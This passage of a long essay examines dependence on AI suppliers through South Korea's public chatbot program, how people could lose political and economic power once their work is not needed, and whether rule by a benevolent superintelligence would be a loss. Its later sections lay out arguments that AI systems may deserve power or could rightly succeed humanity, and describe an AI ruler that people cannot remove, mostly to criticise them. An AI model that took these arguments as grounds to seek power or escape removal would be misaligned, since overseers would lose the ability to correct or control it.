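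The service may not stay free after 2028, when the public support that keeps it free is due to end. The minister in charge, Bae Kyung-hoon, plans to discuss with the companies how to keep it free after that, according to 경향신문's *한글 쓰듯…‘모두의 AI’ 연내 쓴다*. The government also intends to withdraw its support gradually once the platforms have revenue of their own. Korean users could then face a price rise from a Korean company. President Lee Jae-myung doesn't want the service to be free even now. At a Cabinet meeting on December 1, he said people undervalue what they get for nothing and suggested giving them vouchers that the companies would compete for.

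Lee also asked why anyone would switch from a chatbot they already find convenient. Bae replied that the Korean services had reached more than 90% of the performance of paid foreign ones, but admitted they hadn't caught up. In his view, their biggest advantage is that people will be able to handle taxes, certificates and other government business in one place, according to 프레시안's *'외국 AI 90% 성능, 공짜로 쓴다'…"12월 15일 '모두의 AI' 정식 서비스*. Much of that advantage will come later, because the agency running the program plans to focus on the chatbot this year and add specialized agents next year.

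Critics have asked who would compensate a pensioner who lost money because the service gave wrong advice about benefits. Kim Jang-gyeom, an opposition lawmaker, pointed out that people will expect the state to pay because the service carries its name, but parliament's researchers think it would be hard for the state to pay directly. Bae promised to settle how the companies share responsibility, according to 서 and 안 (2026), in *[2026 국감] "모두의 AI 오류 피해 누가 배상하나*. SBS's *모두의 AI, KTX 예매 등 에이전트 서비스 추가…안전장치 강화* (2026) reports that the head of the agency running the program has acknowledged that its planners gave little thought to privacy and side effects at first. Safeguards should have come earlier, since an agent that applies for welfare needs a lot of personal information about the applicant.

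The agents will also depend on other organizations giving them access to their systems. Pickle, a private Korean agent that gained 400,000 monthly users in about 40 days, has already lost access to the national railway's booking system. Korea's three mobile carriers have restricted the inquiries that agents can make for customers, citing identity checks and privacy. Two of those carriers, SK Telecom and KT, are about to launch their own agents. Regulators should ensure that the carriers apply the same rules to rivals' agents as to their own.

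### What each protection covers

A public service is one of several ways to reduce a supplier's power. They protect against different things, and some cost very little.

| Protection | What it prevents | Main cost | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Several suppliers** | One company's outage, price rise or refusal | Setting up and testing each one | Faults and government orders that affect all of them |
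| **Data portability** | Losing records and settings in a move | Common formats and some privacy risk | The loss of the model itself |
| **Contract terms** | Sudden changes in price, model or permitted uses | Bargaining, and often a higher price | Government orders, bankruptcy and the end of the contract |
| **Open-weight models run locally** | Remote changes and shutdowns | Hardware, staff and often weaker performance | Models that go out of date, and new chips |
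| **Public models and computing** | Decisions by foreign AI companies | Large public spending | Imported chips and misuse by the state |

A second supplier helps most when it has little in common with the first. Suppose two services are each down 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year. If their failures are unrelated, they are down together for less than an hour a year. If half of each one's downtime comes from a company that both rely on, they are down together for about 44 hours. On November 18, 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for much of the web, made both ChatGPT and Claude hard to reach for around three hours. A second American supplier would also have been little help to a foreign customer if the June order had covered every American model.

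Portability makes it easier to use that second supplier. The EU's Data Act requires cloud companies to help customers leave and bans them from charging for it from January 2027. The cooperative could take its field records and past advice to a rival. But people who lost GPT-4o still had their old conversations and missed how the model replied. Portability also only makes switching easier, since records don't help anyone farm without AI.

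A contract can promise long notice before the supplier withdraws a model, a limit on price increases, and continued access to a fixed version. Large customers such as the US government can bargain for such terms, while small customers do better by bargaining together or relying on consumer law. A private contract would not have stopped the order that Anthropic had 90 minutes to obey, though it could have entitled customers to a refund.

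The developers of *open-weight* models publish the trained parameters so that others can run copies on their own machines. Once the cooperative has a copy, nobody can change it or switch it off remotely. The cooperative could keep a model that diagnoses common leaf diseases and use it only in emergencies, which would be far cheaper than building one. Somebody would have to maintain the computer and test the copy every season, because it wouldn't have been trained on diseases that appeared later. Many of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, but a buyer who already has the files can keep using them without those companies' permission. South Korea also plans to release its state-backed models as open-weight, according to Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Science and ICT Presents Work Plan to Presidential Office*. The disadvantage for everyone else is that nobody can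 recall a copy that turns out to be dangerous.

Public ownership gives a government the most control over a service, but doesn't guarantee that people will use it. Seoul's city government spent about 2 billion won on its own AI system for staff, partly to keep confidential information away from outside companies. In October 2026, 1,887 of about 10,000 eligible employees (18.9%) used it, down from 24.2% at its launch in May. A city councilor, Park Gye-hong, says 63% of officials already use commercial services such as ChatGPT and Claude at work. 류 (2026), in *박계홍 서울시의원 “20억원 들인 서울시 자체 AI, 공무원 80%는 안 쓴다”*, reports that the city has budgeted another 3.5 billion won for the system, while Park wants the city to pay for commercial services and better security.

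Park is probably right about everyday work. A backup can be worth having even if few people use it, but then the city should judge it as a backup, keep it cheap, and test whether staff could do a day's work with it. Most organizations would get more protection from a tested second supplier and a local open-weight model than from a model of their own.

### Does national AI only move the dependence?

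One objection to national AI is that it makes people dependent on their own government instead of a foreign company. A state that handles welfare, taxes and health through one assistant could learn a lot about its citizens, or make life difficult for those it dislikes. There would also be no outside supplier to object, as Anthropic objected to the Pentagon.

Korea's design avoids some of this because three consortia compete, people may still use foreign chatbots, and voters can remove the government but not OpenAI's board. Competition would protect people less if all three consortia had to obey the same order, or if the agents became the only practical way to claim a benefit. A government that wants to avoid dependence should therefore keep offices and phone lines open for people who don't want an agent, even after most people have stopped visiting or calling.

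The other objection is that Korea has only replaced its dependence on American models with dependence on American chips. At a parliamentary hearing in October, the lawmaker Lee Jun-seok asked whether the country had become a "Jensen Huang republic," after Nvidia's chief executive, because it seemed to answer every AI problem by buying more chips. The budget minister, Park Hong-geun, replied that economic security was uncertain and that the country should own the basics, according to 김 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 이준석 "4.7조 프론티어 AI, 한국 전략 안 보여…'젠슨황 공화국' 됐나*.

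Park has a point, because a chip keeps working after its maker stops selling to you. If chips last five years and a country has equal numbers of each age, it would lose a fifth of its computing in the first year of a complete ban on new ones. The American order on Fable 5, by contrast, took effect within hours. A country with years to respond can ration its computing, find other suppliers and negotiate. It would lose much of that time if chips had controls that let a foreign government disable them. Buyers should therefore look closely at proposals, such as Aguirre's, to enforce limits on AI through the chips.

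Korea also has bargaining power, because SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the advanced memory that Nvidia's AI chips need. The Korean chip designer FuriosaAI hopes that Korean processors will eventually produce 70% to 80% of the program's output. That would reduce dependence on Nvidia, although FuriosaAI has its chips made in Taiwan.

Buying chips protects a country only if it can use them in a crisis. 남 and 한 (2026) report in *정부 지원 GPU 70%, 가동률 50% 미만…AI 자원 관리 공백* that around 70% of the chips the Korean government allocated through one support scheme were running at less than half their capacity. Idle chips could serve as a reserve, but someone would need the authority and a plan to reassign them quickly.

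Even if all three consortia meet their targets, they will serve at most 15 million people a month, compared with the 23 million who use generative AI now. If foreign services were suddenly cut off, many Koreans would have to wait for access, though far fewer than if the program didn't exist. The program will probably also lead more people to rely on AI in their daily lives. Lee told his Cabinet that Koreans who don't learn to use it quickly could be left behind. If he persuades them, the country will become more dependent on AI, even as it needs OpenAI and Google less.

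## Political and economic power when people are supported but no longer needed

A country can own its chips, models and data centers and still leave most of its citizens with little bargaining power. Governments and companies now need people to work, pay taxes, buy things and serve in the army, so people can press for better treatment by refusing to do these things. If AI did most of the work and people lived on a share of the proceeds, they might have more money than they do today but almost nothing to withhold.

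Suppose a government takes in 100 a year, and 60 of that depends on people's work, mostly through taxes on what they earn and spend. A year-long general strike threatens that 60, so if the strikers want something that costs 20, the government saves money by giving in. If AI does most of the work and only 15 depends on people, the same strike threatens 15, and the government saves money by waiting for it to end.

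Growth can change this result. If AI raises revenue to 500 and 15% of it still depends on people's work, a strike puts 75 at risk, so the government is better off meeting a demand that costs 20. But people usually want more as their country gets richer. If the demand also grows fivefold, to 100, the government is again better off waiting.

Strikers would also have more to lose. If they live mainly on a government payment, the government can threaten to stop paying them, a one-sided threat like the kind Hirschman described in trade. Some workers would keep more power than you would expect from these numbers, since a few thousand irreplaceable electricians might shut down a whole country.

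### How people could lose influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well today largely because they need people to function. Voting and consumer boycotts help, but the need for human workers, soldiers, officials and audiences may help more. This need is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it. AI could remove it even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked.

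People earn money by doing work that others want, then spend it on what they want. By the measure Kulveit and colleagues use, pay for labor has been around 60% of American GDP for over a century, though some other measures have fallen since 2000. Consumer spending is around 70% of GDP. When AI can do the work for less, companies that keep paying people lose business to those that don't, and the money goes to whoever owns the AI. As ordinary people's share of spending shrinks, fewer companies find it worthwhile to make what those people want.

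Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that companies might not always need customers with wages, because they could sell to governments, rich people and one another. For example, a mine could sell metal to a robot maker and buy its robots, and both could grow without selling anything to households.

In the milder outcome Kulveit and colleagues describe, people live comfortably on dividends or government payments but have less and less influence over what the economy produces. In the harsher one, automated industries outbid people for land and energy until some can't afford necessities. People may get little warning from wages, which rise at first in a simple model based on work by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, then collapse before AI can do every task. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist and one of Kulveit's co-authors, told Wiblin in an interview that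 most people would probably do well for a long time. He expects the frightening phase to begin only when growth has made something basic, perhaps land or energy, scarce again.

Culture has depended on people in a different way, because beliefs and customs spread from person to person. Those that badly harm the people who hold them tend to die out along with their communities. Once AI systems write, recommend and consume much of what circulates, harmful ideas could spread without that limit, though this is the most speculative part of the argument. Kulveit and colleagues give an early example from 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes turned into a moody character called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts ended up in training data, and a few lines of text could later bring out the same character in other companies' models. But people spread Sydney because they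 found it fascinating, so the example is weak evidence that culture can function without them.

States need people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight. Governments that needed skilled workers and willing soldiers had good reason to build schools and extend the vote. Duvenaud thinks this explains much of how well Western states have treated their citizens. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he says. Drago and Laine cite research on a much older shift, in which power spread more widely after iron made it possible to arm large armies. Bronze had been so scarce that only a small elite could fight with it.

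Soldiers can also refuse orders. In December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many of them moved slowly and avoided using force, and lawmakers got inside and voted within hours to end martial law. Autonomous drones would have held back only if someone had designed them to. AI could also help a government detect plans for a protest before it starts.

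Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one of these three systems to correct another can make people dependent in a new way. If the economy stopped paying people, for example, voters could make the state tax AI companies and share out the money, but people would then depend on the state. A government that depends on its citizens' taxes has to keep them productive and fairly cooperative, but once they depend on its payments, they are the ones who have to keep the government friendly.

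Companies can also use economic power to gain political and cultural influence. Tobacco companies spent decades using their profits to shape laws and attitudes to smoking, and AI companies could do the same with far more money. A public that got its news and much of its companionship from AI might be easier to persuade, and a government afraid of falling behind other countries would have its own reasons not to regulate the companies.

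The argument depends on four things going wrong in turn: AI replaces most work, its owners keep most of the gains, governments stop answering to voters, and those governments then fail to recover. If each were 70% likely once the earlier ones had happened, the chance of all four would be about 24%. Duvenaud puts the chance that much of what humanity values will be destroyed by 2100 at 70% to 80%, but that includes other dangers from AI, such as a sudden takeover. 80,000 Hours says in *Gradual disempowerment*, a guide for people choosing careers, that its own view of the likelihood is very uncertain, which seems more reasonable.

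### What oil states suggest

Some governments already depend on revenue that few of their citizens help to produce. Political scientists call them *rentier states*, and most of them sell oil. Countries rich in oil or minerals tend to have slower growth, more poverty and worse government than one would expect from their wealth, a pattern known as the *resource curse*. Drago and Laine use the term *intelligence curse* for a similar danger from AI, in which governments and companies that earn their money from AI lose their incentive to invest in people. For example, a state that doesn't need skilled workers has no economic reason to improve its schools.

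Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their revenue. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5% of the total in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil provides about 75% of Saudi Arabia's revenue and 30% of Norway's, and mining provides about a third in the Democratic Republic of Congo. Norway and Congo get similar shares of their revenue from natural resources but have very different living standards, so the share alone can't show whether a country has a problem.

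Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had been under one ruler since the 1970s. Oman's sultan built up public services, and deaths among young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. Equatorial Guinea's president and his circle kept most of the money, and child deaths there fell only from 263 to 109. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog argue that oil-rich rulers spend on the population when they fear a revolt. AI could weaken that fear by making revolts easier to detect and defeat.

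Larger comparisons mostly link oil to less democracy, but researchers disagree about the cause. In 2001, Michael Ross found that countries that exported more oil were less democratic, after allowing for income and other differences. Kevin Tsui estimated in 2011 that finding 100 billion barrels of oil, about what Iraq started with, leaves a country's democracy score almost 20 percentage points below its trend after 30 years. But bad government could also make a country look dependent on oil, because dictators who ruin other industries are left with little else. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo compared countries with their own past, in some cases back to 1800, and found no sign that oil had made them less democratic. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied that the harm began in the 1970s, when many governments took over their oil industries and kept far more of the money.

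Asking people to pay taxes seems to make them want a say in how the government spends the money. In 2016, a provincial government in the Democratic Republic of the Congo sent property tax collectors to randomly chosen neighborhoods of the city of Kananga. Jonathan Weigel found that people in those neighborhoods became about five percentage points more likely to attend public meetings or submit an evaluation of the government, even though most of them never paid. A government that only hands out money may therefore hear less from its citizens.

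Norway was a stable democracy with little corruption before it found oil, and it saved most of the income. Its fund is now worth over $2 trillion, or more than $390,000 per citizen (Zuckerman, 2026, *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*). Drago and Laine cite research that most states became less democratic after finding oil, but that those with strong democracies did not. This is encouraging for today's democracies, but most Norwegians of working age still have jobs and pay taxes, so Norway doesn't show what would happen if the state no longer needed them.

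Qatar comes closer to supporting citizens without needing their work. Foreigners make up nearly 90% of its population and do almost all the work in private companies, while citizens have high incomes and generous public services. Citizens have little political power, and in 2024 they voted by about nine to one to let the emir appoint the whole legislature again, three years after they had first elected most of it. The economy depends far more on migrant workers than on citizens, yet the workers have even less power. Being needed protects people only if they can safely refuse to work, and these workers can't, because employers can replace them and the state can deport them.

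AI could concentrate power more than oil does, or less. Oil runs out, so rulers have some reason to develop other industries, and they still need people to run the wells and guard the palace. Drago and Laine expect neither limit to apply to AI. But oil enriches governments because a few people control a scarce product. If many companies sold equally good AI, competition would pass most of the gains on to customers through lower prices, leaving less for any one group to seize.

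### Carvalho's comparison with colonized societies

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) explores what he calls a tail risk, a catastrophic outcome that may be unlikely. He doubts that cheap AI would prevent it, because the rich would still stop needing everyone else. Even feudal lords needed peasants to grow their food, and owed them protection in return. Carvalho imagines a family that converts its car factory to make robots for its own use. The robots grow the family's food and do its housework, so the family pays no wages and sells no cars, and the state has no transactions to tax. Such families would have no material reason to support a basic income, and they might feel little sympathy for other people if they seldom met them.

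Carvalho also fears that people's abilities would collapse, and thinks the closest precedent may be colonialism's effect on indigenous societies. Many could no longer maintain ways of working, worshipping and living together that they had practiced for thousands of years. Addiction and other social problems followed, and many people could neither return to their old way of life nor fit into the new one. AI might have a similar effect if young people saw no point in learning and had few working adults to learn from.

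The comparison with colonial rule fails in an important way, as Carvalho's own list of colonial policies shows. Colonial governments took land and children by force and attacked religious and political traditions, and imported diseases killed a large part of many populations. Losing paid work would be a much smaller shock than all of these losses at once. People who accept AI also usually gain something from it, and in democracies they start out with votes, courts and property.

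The later experience of one indigenous community suggests that income without work doesn't have to harm people. In 1996, the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians, in North Carolina, began paying part of its casino profits equally to all its members. Randall Akee and colleagues found that for the poorest families, an extra $4,000 a year led to about one more year of schooling by age 21. It also made teenagers 22% less likely to have committed a minor crime. Parents kept working about as much as before, so this doesn't show what happens when jobs disappear. But the tribe owned the casino and decided for itself to share the profits, a form of control that colonized peoples had lost.

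### Reasons to expect people to keep their power

Retired people already live well without working. In the United States, Social Security and Medicare, which mainly serve them, take up about a third of federal spending, and politicians seldom dare to cut these programs because older people vote in large numbers. Workers also have a reason to support the programs, since they pay for them and expect to use them one day. If nobody worked, people living on public payments would lack these allies, but nearly every voter would receive the payments and have a reason to defend them.

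People could also live on legally protected savings and shares, but they could lose power even while they remain comfortable. Suppose a household's savings grow by 3% a year after it pays its bills, while the economy's total wealth grows by 10%. The household gets richer every year, but its share of the total halves about every ten and a half years.

Duvenaud compares this to the English aristocracy, which owned the land and had the best political connections before the Industrial Revolution but mostly missed out on the new wealth. The example is less gloomy than it sounds, because aristocrats' property rights lasted long after they had lost most of their power. Guy Shrubsole estimated in 2019 that they and the gentry still owned about 30% of England. Duvenaud concedes that people might be able to collect a small share of the machine economy forever.

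Votes and laws may also last for non-economic reasons. Disabled Americans won broad legal protection in 1990 with little economic power, mostly through protest and persuasion. Drago and Laine accept that Enlightenment ideas helped free people, and that cultures and institutions can resist incentives for a long time.

Duvenaud expects protest to become harder. Most people today have to be at work, so they can't block roads all week, and governments have to let them move freely. If 30% or 40% of people had no job and plenty of time to protest, he thinks governments would feel forced to restrict them. People who shared a fixed sum would also have reasons to argue that others deserved less of it. He admits that the sum wouldn't have to be fixed, because people could campaign together to raise it.

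Human work may keep some value, since most parents would probably want a human teacher for their children even if an AI system taught better. Drago and Laine reply that somebody still has to pay for the school. People who received a payment could hire one another as teachers, carers or musicians. This would give many of them a purpose and extra money, but it would give them little leverage over AI's owners, because a strike would mostly hurt other people who live on the same payment.

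In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that gradual scenarios show a society sliding toward catastrophe without real opposition. In his view, they include feedback that makes matters worse and leave out feedback that would slow the process. People also act on what they expect to happen. When enough customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail, even if it was sound. Fear of AI could similarly cause an upheaval, which Jedlička calls a "social singularity," well before AI can replace most workers.

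Byrne (2026) notes in *A Piece of the Machine* that politicians as different as Senator Bernie Sanders and Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, have already called for a halt to new data centers. Kulveit and colleagues consider such resistance, but they expect companies and countries that hold back to lose out to those that don't. Jedlička is right that this is a prediction about politics, and that countries may respond very differently. His critique is a reason to think a slow, quiet loss of power is less likely, but not that a good outcome is more likely, since conflict could also end in a crackdown.

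Another reason for optimism, according to 80,000 Hours, is that advanced AI could help people solve this problem too. It could explain a bill to every voter or find a clause that weakens their rights. It would help most if ordinary people could use systems about as good as those that governments and large companies use.

### Who could take the support away

People with little left to bargain with need to know who could end their support, as well as how large it is. Alaska has the longest experience with a regular payment to everyone. In 1976, voters amended the state's constitution to put at least a quarter of certain oil and mineral revenues into a permanent fund. The state may invest the fund's capital but not spend it. Since 1982, the fund has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend, usually between $1,000 and $2,000. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that the dividend hasn't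 reduced employment overall, though more people work part time. The payment is too small to show what people would do if they received enough to live on.

Alaskans have strongly defended the dividend. In 1999, more than 80% of voters rejected a plan to spend some of the fund's earnings on government. But in 2016, after falling oil prices had caused a large budget deficit, Governor Bill Walker vetoed half the money for the dividend, which cut each resident's payment from about $2,050 to $1,022. The state's supreme court upheld the veto the next year because the constitution protects the fund's capital but leaves the dividend to the yearly budget. Walker's successor, Mike Dunleavy, won office promising much larger payments, but lawmakers have mostly refused to fund them, and the 2025 dividend was only $1,000. The capital stayed protected, but Alaskans lost much of the dividend even though they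 could vote the whole time.

In June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to give the public half of the largest American AI companies, according to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. He pointed to Alaska as a model for sharing the wealth from AI, according to Futurism's *Bernie Sanders Announces Plan to Seize Half of AI Industry*. Companies with annual AI sales of more than $200 million would make a one-time transfer of half their stock to a public fund, which Sanders values at $7 trillion. Paying out 5% of that a year would give each American slightly more than $1,000. To pay everyone $20,000 a year at the same rate, the fund would need nearly $140 trillion.

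For now, the shares would matter more for their voting rights. According to The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Unveils Plan for Public Ownership of AI*, a commission could use them to block decisions that are bad for the country. The president would nominate its seven members and the Senate would confirm them, so a party that controlled both could gain great influence over the AI industry. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* shows that such power can grow quickly. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a think tank that favors limited government, said the administration had acquired these stakes without approval from Congress. He also warned that a government that owns part of a company may favor it over its rivals.

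AI companies have also shown interest in public ownership. OpenAI suggested a public wealth fund in April 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026). Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* adds that the fund would cover every citizen, including people with no investments. Zuckerman suspects that OpenAI and Anthropic may see such a fund partly as insurance against regulation. Voters whose dividends depended on AI profits might well oppose a safety rule that reduced those profits.

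A fund doesn't have to pay cash. Texas and New Mexico spend theirs mainly on education (Fortune, 2026). That may do more good per dollar, but people notice a smaller check sooner than a slightly worse school, so a cash dividend is probably easier to defend against cuts. Elon Musk has called for a "universal high income," while Sam Altman of OpenAI has proposed "universal basic compute," which would give people free access to AI itself. People would lose that benefit if the company cut off their access to its machines.

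| Form of support | Who could take it away | What would make that harder |
|---|---|---|
| **Cash income** | A legislature or governor, in one budget | A constitutional right to a minimum amount |
| **Public fund** | Lawmakers, or whoever appoints its managers | Protected capital and a payout fixed by the constitution |
| **Shares in people's own names** | A state that seized them, or companies that diluted them | Courts, and a ban on selling them |
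| **Free computing power** | The company that supplies it | Several suppliers and long contracts |
| **Political rights** | A government whose forces would obey any order | Human soldiers, judges and election officials |

Shares in people's own names are harder for a government to take away than a yearly payment, because the government would have to seize property from millions of individuals. But people can also lose their shares by selling them. In 1992, Russia gave nearly every citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. Many sold their vouchers for very little, often because they needed cash during high inflation, and a small group of buyers ended up owning much of Russian industry. A ban on selling AI shares would prevent this, but it would also stop people from using their wealth in an emergency.

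Political rights can protect all the other forms of support, because voters can remove a government that cuts their income. Carvalho would strengthen these rights by choosing some lawmakers at random, as courts choose jurors. These lawmakers would need no campaign donations from AI companies, though lobbyists could still try to influence them in office. But no voting system helps much if a government can ignore the result. A country could therefore keep people in its army, police, courts and election offices, even where AI would do the job better, so that some could refuse an illegal order.

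Constitutional protection for an income from AI will be easier to win while a general strike still threatens 60 of the government's 100 than when it threatens 15. Alaskans protected their fund's capital in 1976, a year before oil began to flow through the pipeline that made the state rich. By the time large sums arrived, anyone who wanted to spend the capital had to persuade a majority of voters to change the constitution.

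## Whether handing control to a benevolent AI would be a loss

Emergency drills, second suppliers and human judges help people stay in charge, but some thoughtful people doubt that staying in charge is worth the trouble. Suppose the farming cooperative's service had never favored a brand of pesticide and now runs the whole valley. It plans the planting, shares out the water and settles quarrels, all better than the members' meeting did. The stream is cleaner and nobody is poor. The members couldn't remove the service, but none of them wants to. It is hard to say what, if anything, they have lost.

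### The case for handing over control

People have often governed badly. Twentieth-century wars killed tens of millions, and so did a famine that government policy caused in China around 1960. Nearly five million children under five still die every year, mostly from causes that doctors know how to prevent or treat. An AI ruler that halved those deaths would save more than two million children a year, and anyone who would rather keep humans in charge has to explain why self-rule matters more.

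Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, rejects AI rule but considers this appeal to results the strongest argument for it. Supporters add that AI would decide more consistently because it has no moods and fewer biases. *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026) traces the idea that whoever sees more governs better to Plato's philosopher-kings. It objects that AI picks up biases from its training, and that noticing a policy's failures doesn't give anyone the right to decide which failures matter. It also warns that the AI's developers and operators would end up with the power to correct it. This is a serious problem, but supporters imagine a system that no company could use for its own ends, and their case is easier to judge on that assumption.

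Supporters also distinguish violent disempowerment, in which AI systems would kill people or seize their property, from a peaceful kind, in which people would keep their property and legal rights but their share of wealth, prestige and decision-making would shrink. Much of the fear of AI is about violence, so it isn't necessarily a reason to fear a peaceful decline. But the decline would stay peaceful only as long as the AI systems respected rights that people could no longer enforce.

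Some supporters think AI systems may deserve power for their own sake. Parents raise children who will one day replace them, and nobody calls that a catastrophe. If an AI system had a mind as rich as a grown child's, it would be hard to justify making it serve people forever just because it runs on silicon. Most people would be horrified if scientists engineered human beings to want only what their parents wanted, and rewrote the mind of anyone who developed other wishes. Some versions of aligning AI with human preferences are uncomfortably close to this. Freedom for AI might also be safer for people, because a system that can pursue its goals lawfully has less reason to fight.

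This is a good argument against mistreating AI systems with minds of that kind, if they ever exist. It is a weaker argument for AI rule, because adults are free without having authority over everyone else. But equal rights for AI systems could turn into AI rule quite quickly, because copying a program takes much less time than raising a child. In a country with 200 million human voters, AI systems with one vote each could win every election once there were more than 200 million of them.

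The economist Robin Hanson accepts that AI may replace humanity altogether, and thinks of AIs as our descendants. In the Info-Tech interview *AI Is Probably the End of Humanity (and Why That's OK)*, he points out that farmers replaced foragers and industrial societies replaced farmers, and he expects the next, more capable form to dominate too. Values have changed so much over history that he doesn't much mind if our descendants don't share his. He mainly wants there to be many more lives, about as worthwhile as human lives have usually been, in a civilization that keeps growing in ability and wisdom.

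Hanson's history is better evidence about what will happen than about whether it would be good. Farmers drove many foraging peoples off their land, and those foragers gained nothing from what farming later made possible. Farmers, unlike AI systems, were human, so there was no doubt that they could enjoy their lives. Scientists have no agreed test for whether AI systems feel anything. If the systems feel nothing, a galaxy full of them would contain none of the worthwhile lives Hanson hopes for. Chin and colleagues observe that the idea of letting AI succeed humanity is gaining support. They recommend changing such basic goals slowly, so that people can see whether the new goals benefit them.

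### The kind master

Philosophers in the republican tradition (unrelated to the American party) think that the people in the valley have lost their freedom. Their standard example is a slave with a kind master. The master never interferes, but he could start tomorrow and nobody would stop him. These philosophers call this domination, even though the master is kind. According to Philip Pettit, the best-known modern republican, it is domination because the master's power is arbitrary, meaning that he doesn't have to take account of the slave's interests or opinions.

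Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies this to superintelligence, AI that is far more capable than people at almost everything. In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as saying that if we're lucky, computers might "decide to keep us as pets." Sparrow replies that pets are still pets when their owners are kind. Making a superintelligence friendly would improve how it treated people, but they would be able to live as they pleased only because it let them. Knowing this, they would start trying to please it. Pettit's "eyeball test" for freedom is whether people can look each other in the eye as equals, and Sparrow thinks nobody could pass it with a superintelligence.

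Republican political theorists don't object to all interference. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) repeats Pettit's example of an alcoholic who is grateful to someone for locking up the drinks. Similarly, a person who asks an AI system to block gambling sites, and can cancel the block, is not dominated by the system. Someone who constantly praises a bad-tempered spouse to avoid a scene is in a worse position, even on days when the spouse does nothing.

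Critics of republicanism such as Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer think that freedom depends on how likely interference is. They can agree that the anxious spouse is less free, because speaking frankly would bring trouble. But a gentle giant who could crush a village, and almost certainly never will, takes very little freedom from the villagers. On this view, a friendly AI would reduce people's freedom less than republicans think, but the difference is smaller if its rule is permanent, because small yearly risks add up. An AI with a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of turning against people would have about a 10% chance of doing so within a century and a 63% chance within a thousand years.

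Sparrow also considers an AI guaranteed never to want to harm anyone. He admits that this case strains republican ideas, but thinks people would still be unfree, because the AI could harm them if it wanted to. This seems too strong, since if nothing could ever lead the AI to use its power against people, it is hard to see why they should give up much to escape it. Sparrow is more convincing when he doubts that anyone could build such a guarantee into a superintelligence. Making its motives permanent would also lock in any mistake in its idea of what is good for people.

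Some philosophers use republican ideas to defend rule by machine. Hamilton discusses an argument by Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram that algorithms could reduce domination, because they have no will of their own and leave officials less room for prejudice or bad temper. A migrant worker whose employer can have them deported already has a master, and might prefer a program that treats all workers alike. Sparks and Jayaram add that citizens must have equal influence over the people behind the program. Their argument works best for software that applies published rules, and is weaker for a superintelligence that pursued its own goals, since that would come much closer to having a will.

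### Parents, doctors and central banks

People often accept that others have more power than they do. Few feel enslaved by their surgeon or by the officials who set interest rates, and most children are better off for having parents who overrule them. Anyone who objects to handing control to a benevolent AI has to explain how it differs from these cases.

| | Who can judge the results | How the power ends |
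|---|---|---|
| **Parents** | Relatives, teachers and courts | The child grows up, or a court steps in |
| **Doctors** | Patients, other doctors and regulators | The patient refuses treatment or goes elsewhere |
| **Central banks** | Anyone who can see inflation figures | Lawmakers change its leaders or its mandate |
| **A superintelligent ruler** | People, but perhaps only with its help | It agrees to step down |

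Power can be acceptable even when the person under it can't end it, as with parents and small children. But other adults can step in, and good parents try to raise children who can manage without them. Adults often object to living under someone else's care. In 2008, a California court gave Britney Spears's father and others control over her money and much of her life. Her finances recovered and she continued to perform, but in 2021 she told the court that the arrangement was abusive, and a judge ended it.

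A surgeon has complete power over an unconscious patient, but the patient agreed to the operation, other staff are watching, and a surgeon who abuses that power can lose their license. Doctors can't operate on a competent adult who refuses, even if the refusal is foolish. The philosopher David Estlund uses the name "expert/boss fallacy" for the assumption that knowing better gives someone the right to command.

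Central banks are the closest comparison, because they make decisions for millions of people who don't understand those decisions. Rost points out that several checks on central banks work independently of one another. A bank can be secretive about its reasoning and still have to answer lawmakers' questions, and lawmakers who dislike the answers can replace its leaders. These checks would fail together if an AI were far beyond its overseers' understanding, because each depends on the overseers being able to tell good work from bad.

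The power to dismiss therefore explains most of the difference, provided that it includes cases where somebody else can dismiss on a person's behalf. It also has to work against a ruler who doesn't want to go. Rome could appoint a dictator for up to six months in an emergency. Cincinnatus, who took the post in 458 BC, is said to have won his war and resigned after about two weeks. Julius Caesar became dictator for life in 44 BC, and a group of senators saw no way to remove him except to kill him.

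An AI's good record might partly make up for people being unable to end its rule. According to the philosopher Joseph Raz, an authority is legitimate if following it helps people do what they already have good reason to do. Patients can judge doctors by this standard without understanding medicine. Rost replies that a superintelligence could influence the statistics people used to judge it, and might be the only one able to tell whether those statistics measured the right things. This objection is less convincing for the plainest results, such as child deaths, which anyone can count, than for harms that take decades to appear or for judging how life would have gone under a different ruler.

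Rost takes these tests from democratic theory, so a reader might suspect that AI rule was bound to fail them. Rost answers that not every unelected body fails them, since central banks largely pass the accountability test. That is a fair answer to the suspicion, but someone who cares only about results could still ask why a ruler has to pass the tests at all.

### What a benevolent AI would have to want

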